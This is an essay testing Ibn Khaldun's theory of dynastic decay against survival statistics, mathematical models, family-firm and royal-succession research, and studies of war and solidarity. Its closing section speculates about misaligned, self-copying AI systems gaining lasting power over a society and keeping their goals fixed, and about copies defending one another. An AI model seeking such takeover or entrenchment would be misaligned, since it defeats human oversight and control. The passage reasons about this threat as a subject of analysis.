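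He had set out to check a 2011 study in which Samuel Arbesman found exponential lifetimes, with a mean of about 220 years, among some forty ancient empires. At that rate, 58 per cent would outlast 120 years. Harper, in *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences*, found a similar pattern in a list of 87 civilisations that Kemp had published in 2019. He estimated a constant risk of collapse of 0.35 per cent a year, so half would be gone after about 198 years. (Harper gives 82 years, which is an arithmetical slip.) Harper's method was cruder than Ciliberti's, since he fitted a straight line to a handful of points and left out one that did not fit. Still, Kemp compiled both this list and the larger one in which his team found ageing, so the answer seems to depend a good deal on which states are included.

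A third possibility is that a dynasty's risk of ending falls with age. Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, mentions a study of 22 Chinese dynasties whose lengths followed a power law, with many short lifetimes and a few very long ones. Under a power law, each year a dynasty survives improves its chances of surviving the next. But 22 dynasties are too few to distinguish a power law from other curves with much confidence.

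Ciliberti also estimated each empire's size over time by counting the modern countries it covered. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew to their full size and kept it until they ended. Only the longer-lived ones shrank noticeably before the end, over about the last fifth of their lives. Ibn Khaldun thought a declining dynasty lost its outer provinces before its centre, which fits the long-lived empires better than the short-lived ones he was mainly trying to explain. The measure is coarse, though, because an empire could lose half of what is now Algeria and still cover the same number of modern countries.

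### Why the studies disagree

None of these studies counts exactly what Ibn Khaldun wrote about, which was ruling groups. Scheffer and colleagues counted states, and Ciliberti counted empires, which he defined as one ruling polity with one or more others under it. A ruling group can fall while its state survives, and lists like these mix the lifetimes of families with those of institutions. Kemp's dataset treats some changes of dynasty in China, and Rome's change from republic to empire, as the end of a state. Ciliberti counts every Chinese dynasty separately but does not divide the Roman or Byzantine empires by dynasty, although many families ruled each of them.

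The states missing from the data may matter even more. Kemp's dataset includes only states whose institutions could work without relying on the ruler's charisma. This probably leaves out many kingdoms that broke up when their founder died, and short-lived kingdoms are also less likely to leave records. If these early failures are missing, young states will look safer than they were. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) quotes the Scheffer paper's conclusion that new states have "some benefit of youth". Part of this benefit may come from how Kemp chose the states.

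Ciliberti's list includes more very short-lived and very long-lived polities than Kemp's. It includes Queen Zenobia's kingdom of Palmyra, the Third Reich and the Korean Empire, which each lasted only a few years. Elam, in ancient Iran, and Venice are among its five longest-lived polities. Kemp left out Elam and Venice, along with 28 others whose dates or status as states he considered too uncertain. Adding very short and very long lifetimes makes a dataset look more exponential.

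Other evidence suggests that young states can be fragile. *Cliophysics*, a statistical study of modern African polities, found U-shaped failure rates in some countries. The risk was high just after a new political order began, lower for a while, and then higher again as the government lost legitimacy. Modern African governments are very different from medieval dynasties, but the U shape is at least as plausible for a new dynasty as a low initial risk, because the founder has just shown that a strong enough group can take the throne.

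The absence of short-lived states from the data could explain why the risk appears low in the first few decades, but it less convincingly explains why the risk keeps rising into the second century. The repeat analysis with Seshat is somewhat reassuring, but it isn't fully independent, because Kemp took some of the states in his own dataset from Seshat.

Dates are another source of error. The Byzantine Empire ended in 1453 if we go by the final fall of Constantinople, or in 1204 if we go by its capture by crusaders. Some might choose the seventh century, when the empire lost so much territory to the Arabs. Scheffer's team used both early and late estimates for each state. That protects their result against errors in individual dates, but not against a shared tendency among historians to divide the past into periods of a convenient length.

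Dynasties could also be ageing even if the average hazard rate is flat. Suppose half of all dynasties are weak and have a 1 per cent risk of falling each year, while the other half are strong and have a 0.2 per cent risk. At first the average risk is 0.6 per cent. After 200 years most of the weak ones have gone, and the average risk among the survivors is only about 0.33 per cent, although no dynasty has become safer. If every dynasty were also slowly ageing, the two effects could cancel out. This might be why the risk in Scheffer's data stops rising after two centuries.

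The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both Scheffer's team and Ciliberti put the typical lifetime at about two centuries, and neither found that a state's risk of ending keeps rising after that. They differ about the first two centuries, where states missing from the data distort the results most. The risk may rise somewhat while a state is young, but neither dataset seems to show anything like the steep rise Ibn Khaldun described.

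Kemp reports that dynasties tended to be shorter-lived than other states, often because of succession disputes or because the family lost power. But the risk of a state ending still rose with age when the team left dynasties out. If states without a ruling bloodline also aged, spoiled heirs cannot be the whole explanation. Scheffer says in Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023) that how a state was organised made very little difference to its chances of survival. Ibn Khaldun would have expected it to make a large difference.

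### Dynasties in the Islamic world

The fairest test would use the kind of dynasty Ibn Khaldun knew. The data exist in Bosworth's *The New Islamic Dynasties*, which lists the rulers of 186 dynasties with their dates, but nobody seems to have published a survival analysis of them. The closest studies cover a single region or measure something else.

*Political Instability in Iran at 14th Century*, by Lotfabadi, Khal'atbari and Hassani, calculates that five dynasties of Ibn Khaldun's century lasted 51 years on average. That is less than half his limit, but he never said that every dynasty would reach it. Iran had no central government for much of that time, and Tamerlane's conquests cut short several of its local dynasties. Five cases from such a violent period are weak evidence of how fast a ruling group decays when left alone.

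*A Quantitative Analysis of Reign Lengths of Pre- and Post-Taifa Periods* covers the taifas, the small kingdoms that appeared in Muslim Spain when the Umayyad caliphate there broke up. If we rank the kingdoms of the first taifa period from longest-lived to shortest, their durations fall roughly on a straight line. This means that about the same number of kingdoms ended in their first twenty years as in their next twenty, and so on. Since fewer kingdoms were left each time, the risk to each survivor must have risen with age, although the paper treats the straight line as a sign of randomness.

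Shared timing is a simpler explanation for this pattern than ageing. Most of these kingdoms began within a few decades of one another in the early eleventh century, so the survivors were all of a similar age when the Almoravids conquered most of them in the 1090s. A hazard rate can rise because of what happened in a particular decade, and anyone who considers only age will mistake this for a weakness of old states. Large datasets reduce the problem by mixing many periods, but one conqueror can still end many states at about the same time. The Mongols, for example, destroyed old and young states across much of Asia within two generations.

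Other researchers have measured the reigns of individual rulers. Blaydes and Chaney's results for the Islamic world and western Europe concern how secure a sultan was, not how long his family kept the throne. Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg, in *Here today, gone tomorrow*, studied Chinese emperors from 221 BC to 1911. Half of the reigns ended within ten years, and an emperor who had reigned for thirty years was no more likely to lose his throne in the next year than one who had just been crowned, even though he was much older. This pattern held for more than two thousand years. If political tensions built up during a reign, they had no visible effect on its length. Tensions might still build up over a whole dynasty, and comparing the reigns of its early and late emperors could test this.

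Ibn Khaldun's claim about size is easier to check. He thought that a large founding group conquered a large realm, which then took longer to fall apart. *Cliopatria*, a database of historical borders, includes nearly 700 polities that reached at least 100,000 square kilometres and lasted at least fifty years. Most of them, including most of the largest, lasted a few centuries. Polities became much larger after about 500 BC but did not last any longer. A realm's size is only a rough guide to the size of its founding group, but if his argument were right, we would expect larger realms to have lasted at least somewhat longer.

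### Turchin's model of territory and cohesion

Peter Turchin, who trained as a biologist, turned Ibn Khaldun's idea into mathematics in *Historical Dynamics* (2003). Cheon and Poghosyan (2015), in *Spiral orbits and oscillations in historical evolution of empires*, restate his model as two equations:

d*A*/d*t* = *cSA*(1 − *A*/*h*) − *a*

d*S*/d*t* = *r*(1 − *A*/2*b*)*S*(1 − *S*)

*A* is the size of the state, and *S* is its asabiyyah, on a scale from 0 to 1. The left-hand sides are the rates at which these two quantities change.

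In the first equation, the term *cSA* means that a state grows faster if it is larger and more cohesive, and *c* sets the speed. The factor (1 − *A*/*h*) slows growth as the state approaches *h*, the largest size it could reach. Cheon and Poghosyan relate this limit to the land's resources, and Turchin to how far a state can project its power. The constant *a* is a steady loss, which we can think of as pressure from neighbours. If a state has no cohesion, only this loss remains, so the state shrinks.

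In the second equation, *r* sets how fast cohesion changes. The factor *S*(1 − *S*) makes the change slow when cohesion is almost absent or almost complete, and fastest in between. The factor (1 − *A*/2*b*), where *b* is the width of the frontier zone, sets the direction, so cohesion grows when the state is smaller than 2*b* and declines when it is larger. Turchin reasons that people on a dangerous frontier have to cooperate, so their cohesion grows, while people in the safe interior need one another less, so theirs declines. As a state expands, more of it becomes interior, and at size 2*b* the gains at the frontier equal the losses in the interior.

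Here is what happens to a state that starts at size 0.2 with cohesion of 0.5. The other values come from Cheon and Poghosyan's own examples: *c* = 1, *h* = 1, *a* = 0.03, *r* = 0.25 and *b* = 0.2. The unit of time is arbitrary.

| Time | Size | Cohesion | What is happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | Both are growing |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.55 | Cohesion has just started to fall |
| 6 | 0.72 | 0.46 | The state is still expanding |
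| 11 | 0.83 | 0.19 | Size is at its peak |
| 20 | 0.68 | 0.03 | Almost no cohesion is left |
| 40 | 0.15 | 0.02 | Cohesion is recovering, but too slowly |

The state's cohesion starts to fall when the state reaches size 0.4, less than half of its eventual peak. It therefore looks strongest long after its cohesion has begun to decline, as does a dynasty in Ibn Khaldun's third stage. Once the state has shrunk below 0.4, its cohesion starts growing again, but from too low a level to save it, and the state disappears at about time 45.

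Turchin's model keeps Ibn Khaldun's claim that cohesion grows under danger and is destroyed by success, but omits most of the rest of his theory. The equations don't include wealth, generations or a ruler taking power from his companions, and only size reduces cohesion. A small kingdom that never grew beyond 2*b would become more and more cohesive, however luxurious its court and however many generations it lasted, but Ibn Khaldun would have expected it to decay. The model also gives a single figure for the cohesion of the whole state, whereas he was concerned with the solidarity of its rulers.

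The equations don't predict a life span either. If we double *c*, *r* and *a* together, the same rise and fall takes half as long, so a researcher could choose numbers that produce a decline in 120 years or in 300. To test the model, a researcher would have to estimate the numbers from one set of states and use them to predict the fate of another.

Turchin then simulated many neighbouring states that compete for territory. The states rise and fall repeatedly, and new powers replace old ones much as fresh tribes replace senile dynasties in the *Muqaddimah*. Cheon and Poghosyan say that, with suitable tuning, the results can resemble real history. But a model with enough adjustable numbers can resemble many histories, so the resemblance is weak evidence unless the same settings also work for places and periods that the modeller did not use to choose them.

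### Can culture replace lost cohesion?

In the two equations above, a single state rises and falls only once. Cheon and Poghosyan thought this unrealistic because some states have recovered without anyone replacing them. They added a third quantity, "metaasabiya", for cultural assets such as religion, science and art, which can hold a state together after its original solidarity has weakened. They found an early form of the idea in Ibn Khaldun's description of the court culture that the Arabs developed after conquering Mesopotamia.

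In the larger model, growth depends on a weighted sum of cohesion and culture, so either can support the state. Culture grows only while some cohesion remains, but it keeps growing at sizes where cohesion is already falling. A state may therefore expand a second time, mainly because of culture.

Cheon and Poghosyan ran the model with starting sizes from 0.245 to 0.405 and kept everything else the same. Depending on the starting size, the state rose and fell once, rose and fell twice, or stabilized and survived indefinitely. They compared the lasting states to ancient Egypt and Byzantium. The comparison is only suggestive, because they did not measure culture or cohesion in either. But the model shows how a state could outlive the solidarity of its founders, as the Ottoman Empire seems to have done.

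However, the larger model rules out very little. If a small difference in starting conditions can decide between early collapse and permanent survival, and nobody can measure those conditions, the model will fit any history. Ibn Khaldun's list of exceptions has the same weakness.

Other modellers have replaced cohesion with a kind of founding drive. *Modelling Ethnogenesis* (Piunovskiy and Vasiev, 2022) uses the theory of the Soviet historian Lev Gumilev, who thought that a small minority of driven people, the "passionaries", create a civilisation and then disappear from it. In the model, their numbers surge and fade over about 900 years. Piunovskiy and Vasiev took that figure from Gumilev to set the time scale, and they chose the equations because they produce a single surge. The model shows that Gumilev's idea is mathematically coherent, but it gives no reason to prefer a life span of 900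 years to one of 120.

### A prediction about Saudi Arabia

Turchin also tried to derive a prediction that could be proved wrong. In *Scientific prediction in historical sociology*, Turchin, Grinin and colleagues (2006) started from a different model, loosely based on Ibn Khaldun's ideas, of farming societies with a nomadic elite. They adapted it to modern Saudi Arabia and estimated its parameters from published data. The model predicted that government debt would become unmanageable in 5 to 20 years and that the state would collapse soon afterwards.

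They called this the "Ibn Khaldun scenario". The alternative was the "IMF scenario", in which Saudi Arabia avoids the crisis by reforming its economy and liberalising its politics. The next two decades were supposed to show which scenario was more accurate.

Those two decades ended in 2026, and the Saudi state has not collapsed. High oil prices allowed the government to pay off nearly all of its debt by 2014. It started borrowing again when prices fell, but in 2024 its debt was about 30 per cent of annual national output, which is low by international standards. The IMF scenario has come true only in part. The government launched a large economic reform programme in 2016 but did not liberalise the political system. Mohammed bin Salman, a grandson of the kingdom's founder, became crown prince in 2017 and detained princes and businessmen later that year. Ibn Khaldun would have recognised a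 ruler shutting out his relatives, but he would have expected this to have weakened the family by now.

The prediction of when the state would collapse was wrong. Turchin and colleagues had said that oil prices would affect the timing and that some of their estimates were very rough, so a defender could argue that expensive oil has only postponed the collapse. That is possible, but if the collapse can be postponed indefinitely, the prediction can never fail, and it was attractive in the first place because it could be tested. A collapse on schedule would also have been an odd confirmation of the theory of asabiyyah, because in the model the state collapses when it runs out of money. This is closer to Ibn Khaldun's fiscal argument than to his account of cohesion.

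### Is lost cohesion the cause?

Even if the risk of collapse clearly rose with age, we would not know why older states were more likely to fall. Scheffer and colleagues suggest environmental damage, increasing complexity, growing inequality and institutions that extract wealth from the population. They do not include lost cohesion, although Kemp mentions that inequality and conflict within the elite could increase social friction. All of these could get worse over two centuries, and we cannot separate their effects using only the dates when states began and ended.

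Several models produce the rise and fall of states without assuming that luxury weakens solidarity. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes one in which a state's population grows until there are more members of the elite than positions for them, and the state then breaks down. The first states in a region take about 500 years to reach this point. Later ones start with larger populations and take only about 200, which is close to the lifetimes in the historical data. About 30 per cent of the simulated states end this way, and growing neighbours annex the rest. If real states are similar, when most of them ended depended at least as much on their neighbours' strength as on their own condition.

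*Inequality, unrest and the failure of states* (Lawson and Oak, 2018) models factions that choose between cooperating and rebelling. Cooperating factions pool their resources and divide them according to power, so the strong get stronger. Rebellion causes losses, but it improves the rebelling faction's political position. For a long time, isolated rebellions do little harm. Eventually, enough factions are so weak that one rebellion makes the next worthwhile, and the state suddenly collapses. In this model, a state is least stable when its leaders are most powerful.

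Lawson and Oak's result supports one part of Ibn Khaldun's theory by showing how a ruler who takes everything for himself could bring down his state just when he seems strongest. But the factions in their model calculate what they would gain by rebelling. They do not grow soft or forget their ancestors, and the collapse does not require any faction leader to die. If exclusion alone is enough to produce collapse, a historian who finds that a dynasty excluded its founders' companions and later fell does not need luxury or bad upbringing to explain the fall.

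Societies without dynasties also seem to have become more fragile with time. Kemp describes studies of the first farmers in Europe and of the Pueblo peoples of the American south-west. Both went through repeated cycles of growth and violent crisis, and the Pueblo cycles lasted about two centuries on average. Shortly before each collapse, their populations took longer to recover from shocks such as droughts. These farmers had no conquering tribe that moved into a palace, so something other than the decay of a ruling group must have made their societies more fragile, and it may have affected kingdoms too.

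A constant hazard rate would not prove that cohesion lasts, either. Tim Kohler, the archaeologist on Scheffer's team, told Washington State University that droughts and other disasters are often only triggers, whose effect depends on a society's internal condition. Ibn Khaldun recognised that a senile dynasty can survive until somebody attacks it. If strong challengers appear rarely and at random, the lengths of dynasties could look random even if cohesion declined as he described.

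A direct test would need a measure of cohesion that does not depend on whether the dynasty fell. One possible measure is the share of governors and army commanders who came from the founding tribes in each decade. Researchers could then test whether dynasties in which this share had collapsed were more likely to fall in the next twenty years than other dynasties of the same age. Bosworth's handbook supplies the dates, but researchers would have to collect the appointments from the chronicles.

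## Are heirs really less able or less driven than founders?

Heirs often do worse than founders, and in many firms they also do worse than unrelated managers. But little of the evidence points to comfort, the cause Ibn Khaldun proposed. Other explanations are that a family offers few candidates, that exceptional parents tend to have less exceptional children, and that European royal families harmed their own heirs by marrying relatives. Family status can also last far longer than four generations. The evidence supports Ibn Khaldun better on solidarity, because people who have lived through a war tend to cooperate more with their neighbours. It is still largely unknown whether their children inherit this tendency, and whether comfort destroys it.

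### When a firm passes to an heir

Family firms are easier to study than medieval dynasties because there are thousands of them and they keep accounts. We can use them to see how well heirs do a founder's job, but we can't learn much from them about courage, because people don't risk their lives for a family firm.

*Inheritance Law and Investment in Family Firms* (Ellul and colleagues, 2010) lists six studies in which profits, market valuations or management practices tended to deteriorate after a founder handed over to a descendant. But a firm that survives long enough to be inherited usually had an unusually good founder, so almost any successor would look worse in this comparison.

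A fairer comparison is between heirs and other successors. Pérez-González (2006), in *Inherited Control and Firm Performance*, studied 335 changes of chief executive at listed American companies. In 122 of them, the new chief executive was related to the old one, to the founder or to a large shareholder. Within three years, operating return on assets at these companies was 14 per cent lower than at companies that promoted an unrelated person, and their market value relative to book value was 16 per cent lower. All the companies were founded before 1971 and still listed in 1994, so the sample leaves out any that failed under an heir before then.

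Families also choose when to appoint a relative. If they mostly do so just before business worsens, the heir gets blamed for a decline he did not cause. Bennedsen, Nielsen and colleagues (2007), in *Inside the Family Firm*, dealt with this by using the sex of the departing chief executive's first child. In Denmark, chief executives whose first child was a boy were more likely to hand over to a relative. The sex of a first child is random and should not affect a firm's profits in any other way.

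Suppose a first-born son raises the chance of a family succession by ten percentage points, and firms whose chiefs had first-born sons end up with returns that are 0.4 points lower on average. Only one firm in ten chose differently because of the son, so those firms must account for the whole gap, and family succession must have lowered their returns by about four points each. In the actual data, Bennedsen and colleagues estimated that a family succession cut the operating return on assets by at least four points. A direct comparison of heirs and outsiders had suggested a smaller drop, because Danish families seem to have appointed relatives when prospects were good.

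Most of this research covers rich countries, but VoxDev's *Dynastic family CEO successions lead to worse management* describes similar findings from a 2014 survey of more than 2,700 firms, many of them in emerging economies.

There are exceptions in Japan and France. Among large listed Japanese companies in the second half of the twentieth century, those run by heirs did better than similar companies run by professional managers. French companies run by a founder's descendants also did slightly better than those run by hired managers, although French families may have kept only their best companies. Japanese business families sometimes adopt a capable adult, often a son-in-law, as their heir, which gives them more candidates to choose from. This case could still fit Ibn Khaldun's theory, since an adopted adult did not grow up in the family's luxury.

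### Comfort, or a small pool of candidates?

Pérez-González mentions an explanation close to Ibn Khaldun's, the "Carnegie Conjecture". The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie thought that a large inheritance deadened an heir's energy. American tax records give this some support. The economists Holtz-Eakin, Joulfaian and Rosen reported in 1993 that single people who inherited more than about $150,000 were roughly four times as likely to leave the workforce as those who inherited less than $25,000. But the money itself made it easier for these people to stop working, however they had grown up, whereas Ibn Khaldun claimed that a comfortable childhood forms a softer character. The finding is also less relevant to heirs who take over the family firm, since they have chosen to work.

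Choosing from a small pool of candidates would produce the same poor results even if heirs had not grown soft. Pérez-González quotes the investor Warren Buffett, who compared appointing heirs to choosing an Olympic team from the eldest sons of the previous generation's gold medallists. If an owner has two children, neither is likely to be the best manager available, even if both work as hard as he did. The family chiefs in Pérez-González's sample were also eight years younger on average than the unrelated chiefs when they got the job, so many of them probably had less experience.

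He then divided the heirs by whether they had attended a selective college. Fifty-four had not, and returns at their companies were about 25 per cent lower than at companies with unrelated chiefs. Companies whose heirs had attended a selective college showed no significant gap. Most of the heirs in both groups presumably grew up rich, so comfort did not spoil all of them. It may still have spoiled some, because a rich child who sees no reason to study is less likely to get into a selective college.

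The most serious alternative to Ibn Khaldun's explanation is regression to the mean. People who found a dynasty or a great company tend to be very able and very lucky. Their children inherit only part of the ability and none of the luck. If the correlation between the abilities of fathers and sons is *r*, a son's expected distance above the average is *r* times his father's. The table uses two illustrative values of *r* and starts with a founder three standard deviations above average, ahead of 99.9 per cent of people.

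| Head of the family | Ability if *r* = 0.5 | Ability if *r* = 0.75 | Ibn Khaldun's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 3.00 | 3.00 | Knows what the position cost |
| Son | 1.50 | 2.25 | Slightly below his father |
| Grandson | 0.75 | 1.69 | Lower still, an imitator |
| Great-grandson | 0.38 | 1.27 | Destroys what he inherits |

Regression to the mean produces a decline without anyone becoming lazy. The largest drop comes at the first handover and later drops are smaller, whereas Ibn Khaldun expected the largest to come last. Regression also never brings the typical heir below the population average. Even with the lower correlation, the typical great-grandson is abler than about 65 per cent of people.

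The evidence from family firms so far fits regression to the mean better than Ibn Khaldun's theory, because the firms' results already tend to worsen when the founder's child takes over. But studies seldom follow a family as far as the founder's great-grandson, so they can't rule out a later collapse.

The success of unrelated managers is also a problem for Ibn Khaldun's view that outsiders recruited late in a dynasty's life were poor substitutes for kinsmen. Managers may do better than those recruits did because the courts limit what a chief executive can take from shareholders, whereas nobody could protect the Abbasid caliphs from their Turkish officers.

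### Kings who married their cousins

Ottinger and Voigtländer (2025), in *History's Masters*, studied hereditary rulers directly. They began with the grades that Frederick Adams Woods, an American biologist, gave European monarchs in the early twentieth century for 339 reigns in 13 states between about 1000 and 1800. Woods considered the ruler clearly capable in 123 reigns, clearly incapable in 128 and neither in 88. States tended to do better under abler rulers. A state gained about 11 per cent more territory during a reign if its ruler was one standard deviation abler.

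Woods graded both the rulers and their states, so he may have thought a king able because his kingdom prospered. Even if states are judged by changes in territory instead, the grades for ability still depend on Woods's opinion. Ottinger and Voigtländer therefore used inbreeding, which affected a ruler's ability and which Woods could not have influenced. Heirs took the throne by right of birth, and royal families kept marrying relatives because they did not know that it could harm their children.

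The coefficient of inbreeding is the probability that a person's two copies of a gene both come from the same ancestor. It is 6.25 per cent for the child of first cousins and 25 per cent for the child of a brother and sister. For Carlos II of Spain it was 25.36 per cent. His parents were uncle and niece, which accounts for 12.5 percentage points, and the rest came from earlier marriages within the family. He did not talk until he was four or walk until he was eight. He died childless in 1700, ending the Spanish Habsburg line.

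More inbred rulers were less able, and their states did worse. Ottinger and Voigtländer estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in a ruler's ability expanded the state's territory by 16 per cent and its urban population by 14 per cent. A dynasty might have married within the family because its state was already in trouble, and that trouble might have lasted into the next reign. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only the inbreeding that came from marriages before those of the ruler's parents, and got similar results. Woods's prejudice also worked against the finding, since he expected marriages among successful royal families to produce better rulers.

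Evidence from European monarchies gives Ibn Khaldun some support. An heir's ability could change the fate of a state, and rulers became slightly less able over the centuries as inbreeding built up. But the cause of that decline is biological. Most of these rulers grew up at court, so comfort is unlikely to explain why the more inbred ones did worse.

Comfort may still explain some of the differences in ability that inbreeding does not, since inbreeding and lasting differences between states together account for only about 15 per cent of the variation. Woods also tried to grade intellect separately from moral character, but the great-grandson in the *Muqaddimah* fails because he is arrogant, which a clever king could easily be too.

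Inbreeding can't explain every dynasty's bad heirs either. Most later Ottoman sultans had enslaved mothers from outside the family, so their parents were rarely close relatives.

Ottinger and Voigtländer also scored how much parliaments and other bodies limited each ruler. Where the limits were substantial, a ruler's ability made almost no difference to territory or urban population. In England, able monarchs had better results than less able ones before 1600 but not afterwards, as Parliament grew stronger. Trained officials may have protected the Ottoman state from weak sultans in a similar way.

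Researchers could use the same data to test when ability declines within a dynasty. Ottinger and Voigtländer recorded each monarch's place in his dynasty, but used it only to check that differences between founders and descendants did not explain their results. Comparing the average grades of first, second, third and fourth rulers would show whether ability drops sharply after the founder, as regression to the mean predicts, or later, as Ibn Khaldun thought. Some successive rulers were brothers, so researchers would have to count generations as well as reigns.

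### Families that stay on top for centuries

The French royal family lasted far longer than the four to six generations Ibn Khaldun expected a leading family to last. Hugh Capet became king in 987, and every later king of France until the Revolution of 1789 descended from him. Ibn Khaldun could reply that the French obeyed the family out of habit, and that power passed from one branch to another when a line failed. He would find it harder to explain why ordinary rich families, whom people aren't in the habit of obeying, can also keep some of their status for centuries.

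*Intergenerational mobility in the very long run* (Barone and Mocetti, 2021) compared people living in Florence in 1427 with people who had the same surnames there in 2011. The earnings elasticity was about 0.04, which means that if one family's ancestors earned ten times as much as another's in 1427, the family would earn about 10 per cent more in 2011. The advantage was stronger for property than for earnings. According to VoxEU's *What's your (sur)name?*, which summarises the research, people were also more likely to be lawyers, bankers, doctors, pharmacists or goldsmiths if their surname had been common in the same profession in 1427.

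Ten per cent is a lot after about twenty generations. If each generation kept half of its parents' relative advantage, less than a millionth would remain by now. For 0.04 to remain, each generation would have to keep about 85 per cent. Barone and Mocetti suggest that people rarely changed their social position before industrialisation, and that grandparents and earlier ancestors may affect a person's status independently of the parents.

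Barone and Mocetti matched surnames rather than tracing family trees, so some of the modern Florentines have no connection with the people of 1427. Their data also omit families that died out or left the city, and these may have been the less successful ones. Barone and Mocetti tested for both problems and still found the effect.

The economic historian Gregory Clark had already reached a similar conclusion from rare surnames in several countries. In *The Son Also Rises* (2014), he estimated that families pass on about three-quarters of their underlying status in each generation, so an elite family can take 300 years or more to become average. Critics reply that surnames also reflect ethnicity, region and religion, and that these may keep a whole group rich or poor for reasons unrelated to individual families.

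Clark, and Barone and Mocetti, provide good evidence against a general rule that family status ends after four generations. They do not show that families keep power for as long as they keep status. A Florentine lawyer can keep a modest inherited advantage without being liked, because property law and a degree protect it, whereas a chief needs other men to follow him into battle.

The Medici lost political leadership much faster than they lost their wealth and connections. Cosimo de' Medici took control of Florence in 1434, and the Florentines drove out his great-grandson Piero in 1494. Ibn Khaldun would have predicted this fall in the fourth generation, although the most celebrated of the four leaders was the third, Lorenzo the Magnificent. But the family was still rich and well connected. It returned to power in 1512, soon produced two popes, and later ruled the city as dukes until 1737.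 One family proves little, but its history suggests that wealth and connections can outlast political leadership and help a family regain it.

### Danger and solidarity

Ibn Khaldun thought hardship mattered mainly because it made people depend on one another. The best modern evidence for this comes from wars. *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer, Blattman and colleagues, 2016) reviews nearly 20 studies from more than 40 countries, based on surveys and behavioural experiments. People who had experienced more violence tended to participate more in their communities and behave more generously.

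Some evidence suggests they did so mainly within their own group. Bauer and colleagues warn that this could harden divisions between groups and lead to more fighting. Such loyalty to one's own group resembles asabiyyah. The studies also give some support to Turchin's assumption that cohesion grows on dangerous frontiers.

War doesn't always have this effect. Cassar, Grosjean and Whitt (2013) studied Tajikistan more than a decade after its civil war of the 1990s, in which neighbours had often fought on opposite sides. They found that people who had suffered more violence trusted others in their local community less, but held more strongly to norms of loyalty to kin. This probably wouldn't have surprised Ibn Khaldun, since danger can strengthen loyalty within a clan even when it divides the wider community.

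The Tajik result suggests that war can affect people for ten years or more, and their age at the time may matter. In 2014, Bauer and three colleagues reported experiments in Georgia and Sierra Leone in which war made people fairer towards their own group mainly if they had lived through it between the ages of about seven and twenty. This would fit Ibn Khaldun's belief that habits formed in youth survive later comfort. Younger children may react differently. Conzo and Salustri reported in 2019 that Europeans who had lived through the Second World War in their first six years trusted other people less, even in old age.

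All of these people lived through a war themselves, whereas Ibn Khaldun's second generation learns its solidarity from its parents. To test whether parents pass solidarity on, researchers would have to compare children born after a war whose parents had seen much of it with those whose parents had seen little. The effects of war are also an imperfect guide to the effects of desert life, because a war is a short period of terror and Ibn Khaldun was describing permanent scarcity, in which people always had to rely on their relatives.

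### When brothers inherit together

Bertrand, Johnson and colleagues come closest to measuring solidarity among heirs in *Mixing Family With Business* (2008). They reconstructed the family trees of 93 of the largest business families in Thailand, partly from the memorial books that Thai families publish for funerals. They compared the trees with the 1996 accounts of the families' companies.

Companies did worse if the founder had more sons, especially after he died. The number of daughters or other relatives made much less difference. After the founder's death, his sons also tended to control more of a company than they owned. Someone in that position can gain by moving money out of the company, since other shareholders bear most of the loss. Bertrand and colleagues suggest that the brothers may have been competing to take money out before the others did.

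They acknowledge other possible explanations. Several sons may fill posts that better managers would otherwise hold, and parents with many children have less time and money for each. The accounts also cover only one year, so they cannot show a family falling out over time.

If rivalry is the right explanation, it supports Ibn Khaldun's view that the founder's presence holds his successors together. But the trouble starts among the sons, who in Ibn Khaldun's account still keep much of their fathers' solidarity. He also stressed that a ruler destroys solidarity by taking everything for himself, whereas the Thai brothers seem to have quarrelled because none of them could do so. He did recognise the danger of such rivalry when he argued for a single ruler, and the wars among the Almohad princes are an example of it.

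### Which links in the theory hold?

| Ibn Khaldun's claim | Modern evidence |
|---|---|
| Heirs do a founder's job less well | Supported in many firms, with exceptions in Japan and France |
| Comfort makes them worse | Possible, but selection, regression and inbreeding can produce the same result |
| A family's prestige ends by about the fourth generation | Contradicted for wealth and social status, less clear for leadership |
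| Shared danger creates solidarity | Supported for many wars, mostly within groups |
| Children keep part of their parents' solidarity | Largely untested |
| Comfort and exclusion then destroy it | Largely untested |

The untested claims matter most because Ibn Khaldun's theory is mainly about a group losing its solidarity and only partly about bad heirs. Whether a ruler was mediocre or brilliant, his dynasty could survive if his people still defended him and fall if they did not.

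The claim about comfort would be the easiest to test. Many founders have some children before they become rich and others afterwards. These siblings have the same parents, so inbreeding and regression to the mean should affect them equally, but only the younger ones are born into luxury. If comfort softens people, the older children should work harder and manage better than the younger ones, and the gap should be wider than in families that never became rich. Researchers could test solidarity in a similar way, by checking whether the older children were more willing to help one another when the family was in trouble.

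## Could an AI regime with fixed goals escape this kind of decay?

Suppose AI systems that can copy themselves gain lasting power over a society. They may be misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers did not intend. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that a regime run by AI could pursue any of a wide variety of goals for millions of years. The paper makes a strong case that such a regime could store its goals without loss. It is less clear whether AI systems that keep learning would still act on those goals. A regime could avoid this problem if its AI systems stopped learning, but then it would be safe only if it had no serious rivals.

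### What each cause of decay needs

The forgetting that ruins leading families in Ibn Khaldun's theory depends on power passing to heirs. An AI system that took power could still be running centuries later with its records of the takeover intact, so it would remain in the founder's position. Forgetting could occur, however, if the regime replaced its systems with newly trained successors, which would know about the takeover only from their training data, much as a founder's grandson knows about the founding from stories.

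Softening depends on people whose characters form in childhood. A copied AI system has no childhood, so a copy made in the regime's hundredth year starts with the same dispositions as the first. But Ibn Khaldun's underlying claim was that what people get used to shapes their character, and this could be true of any system that keeps learning from experience. A system that had met no resistance for a century might get worse at dealing with it.

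Exclusion happens only when members want power for themselves. If every copy of an AI wants the same state of the world and does not care which copy brings it about, the copies have no reason to fight over glory. They would also defend one another without feeling kinship, because losing a copy would set back their shared goal. Such a regime would have a substitute for asabiyyah that does not depend on danger or a shared upbringing.

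If each copy wants power for itself, though, copying only produces more rivals. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines that Stalin had uploaded his mind in the 1950s, or trained an AI to imitate him closely, and then filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. MacAskill thinks this regime could have lasted indefinitely if outsiders had left it alone. That seems doubtful, since every officer would have had Stalin's desire for power and his suspicion of anyone close to it. Finnveden and colleagues write that copies of one human brain could come into conflict because people's goals are partly about themselves. They expect newly designed AI systems to be easier to control.

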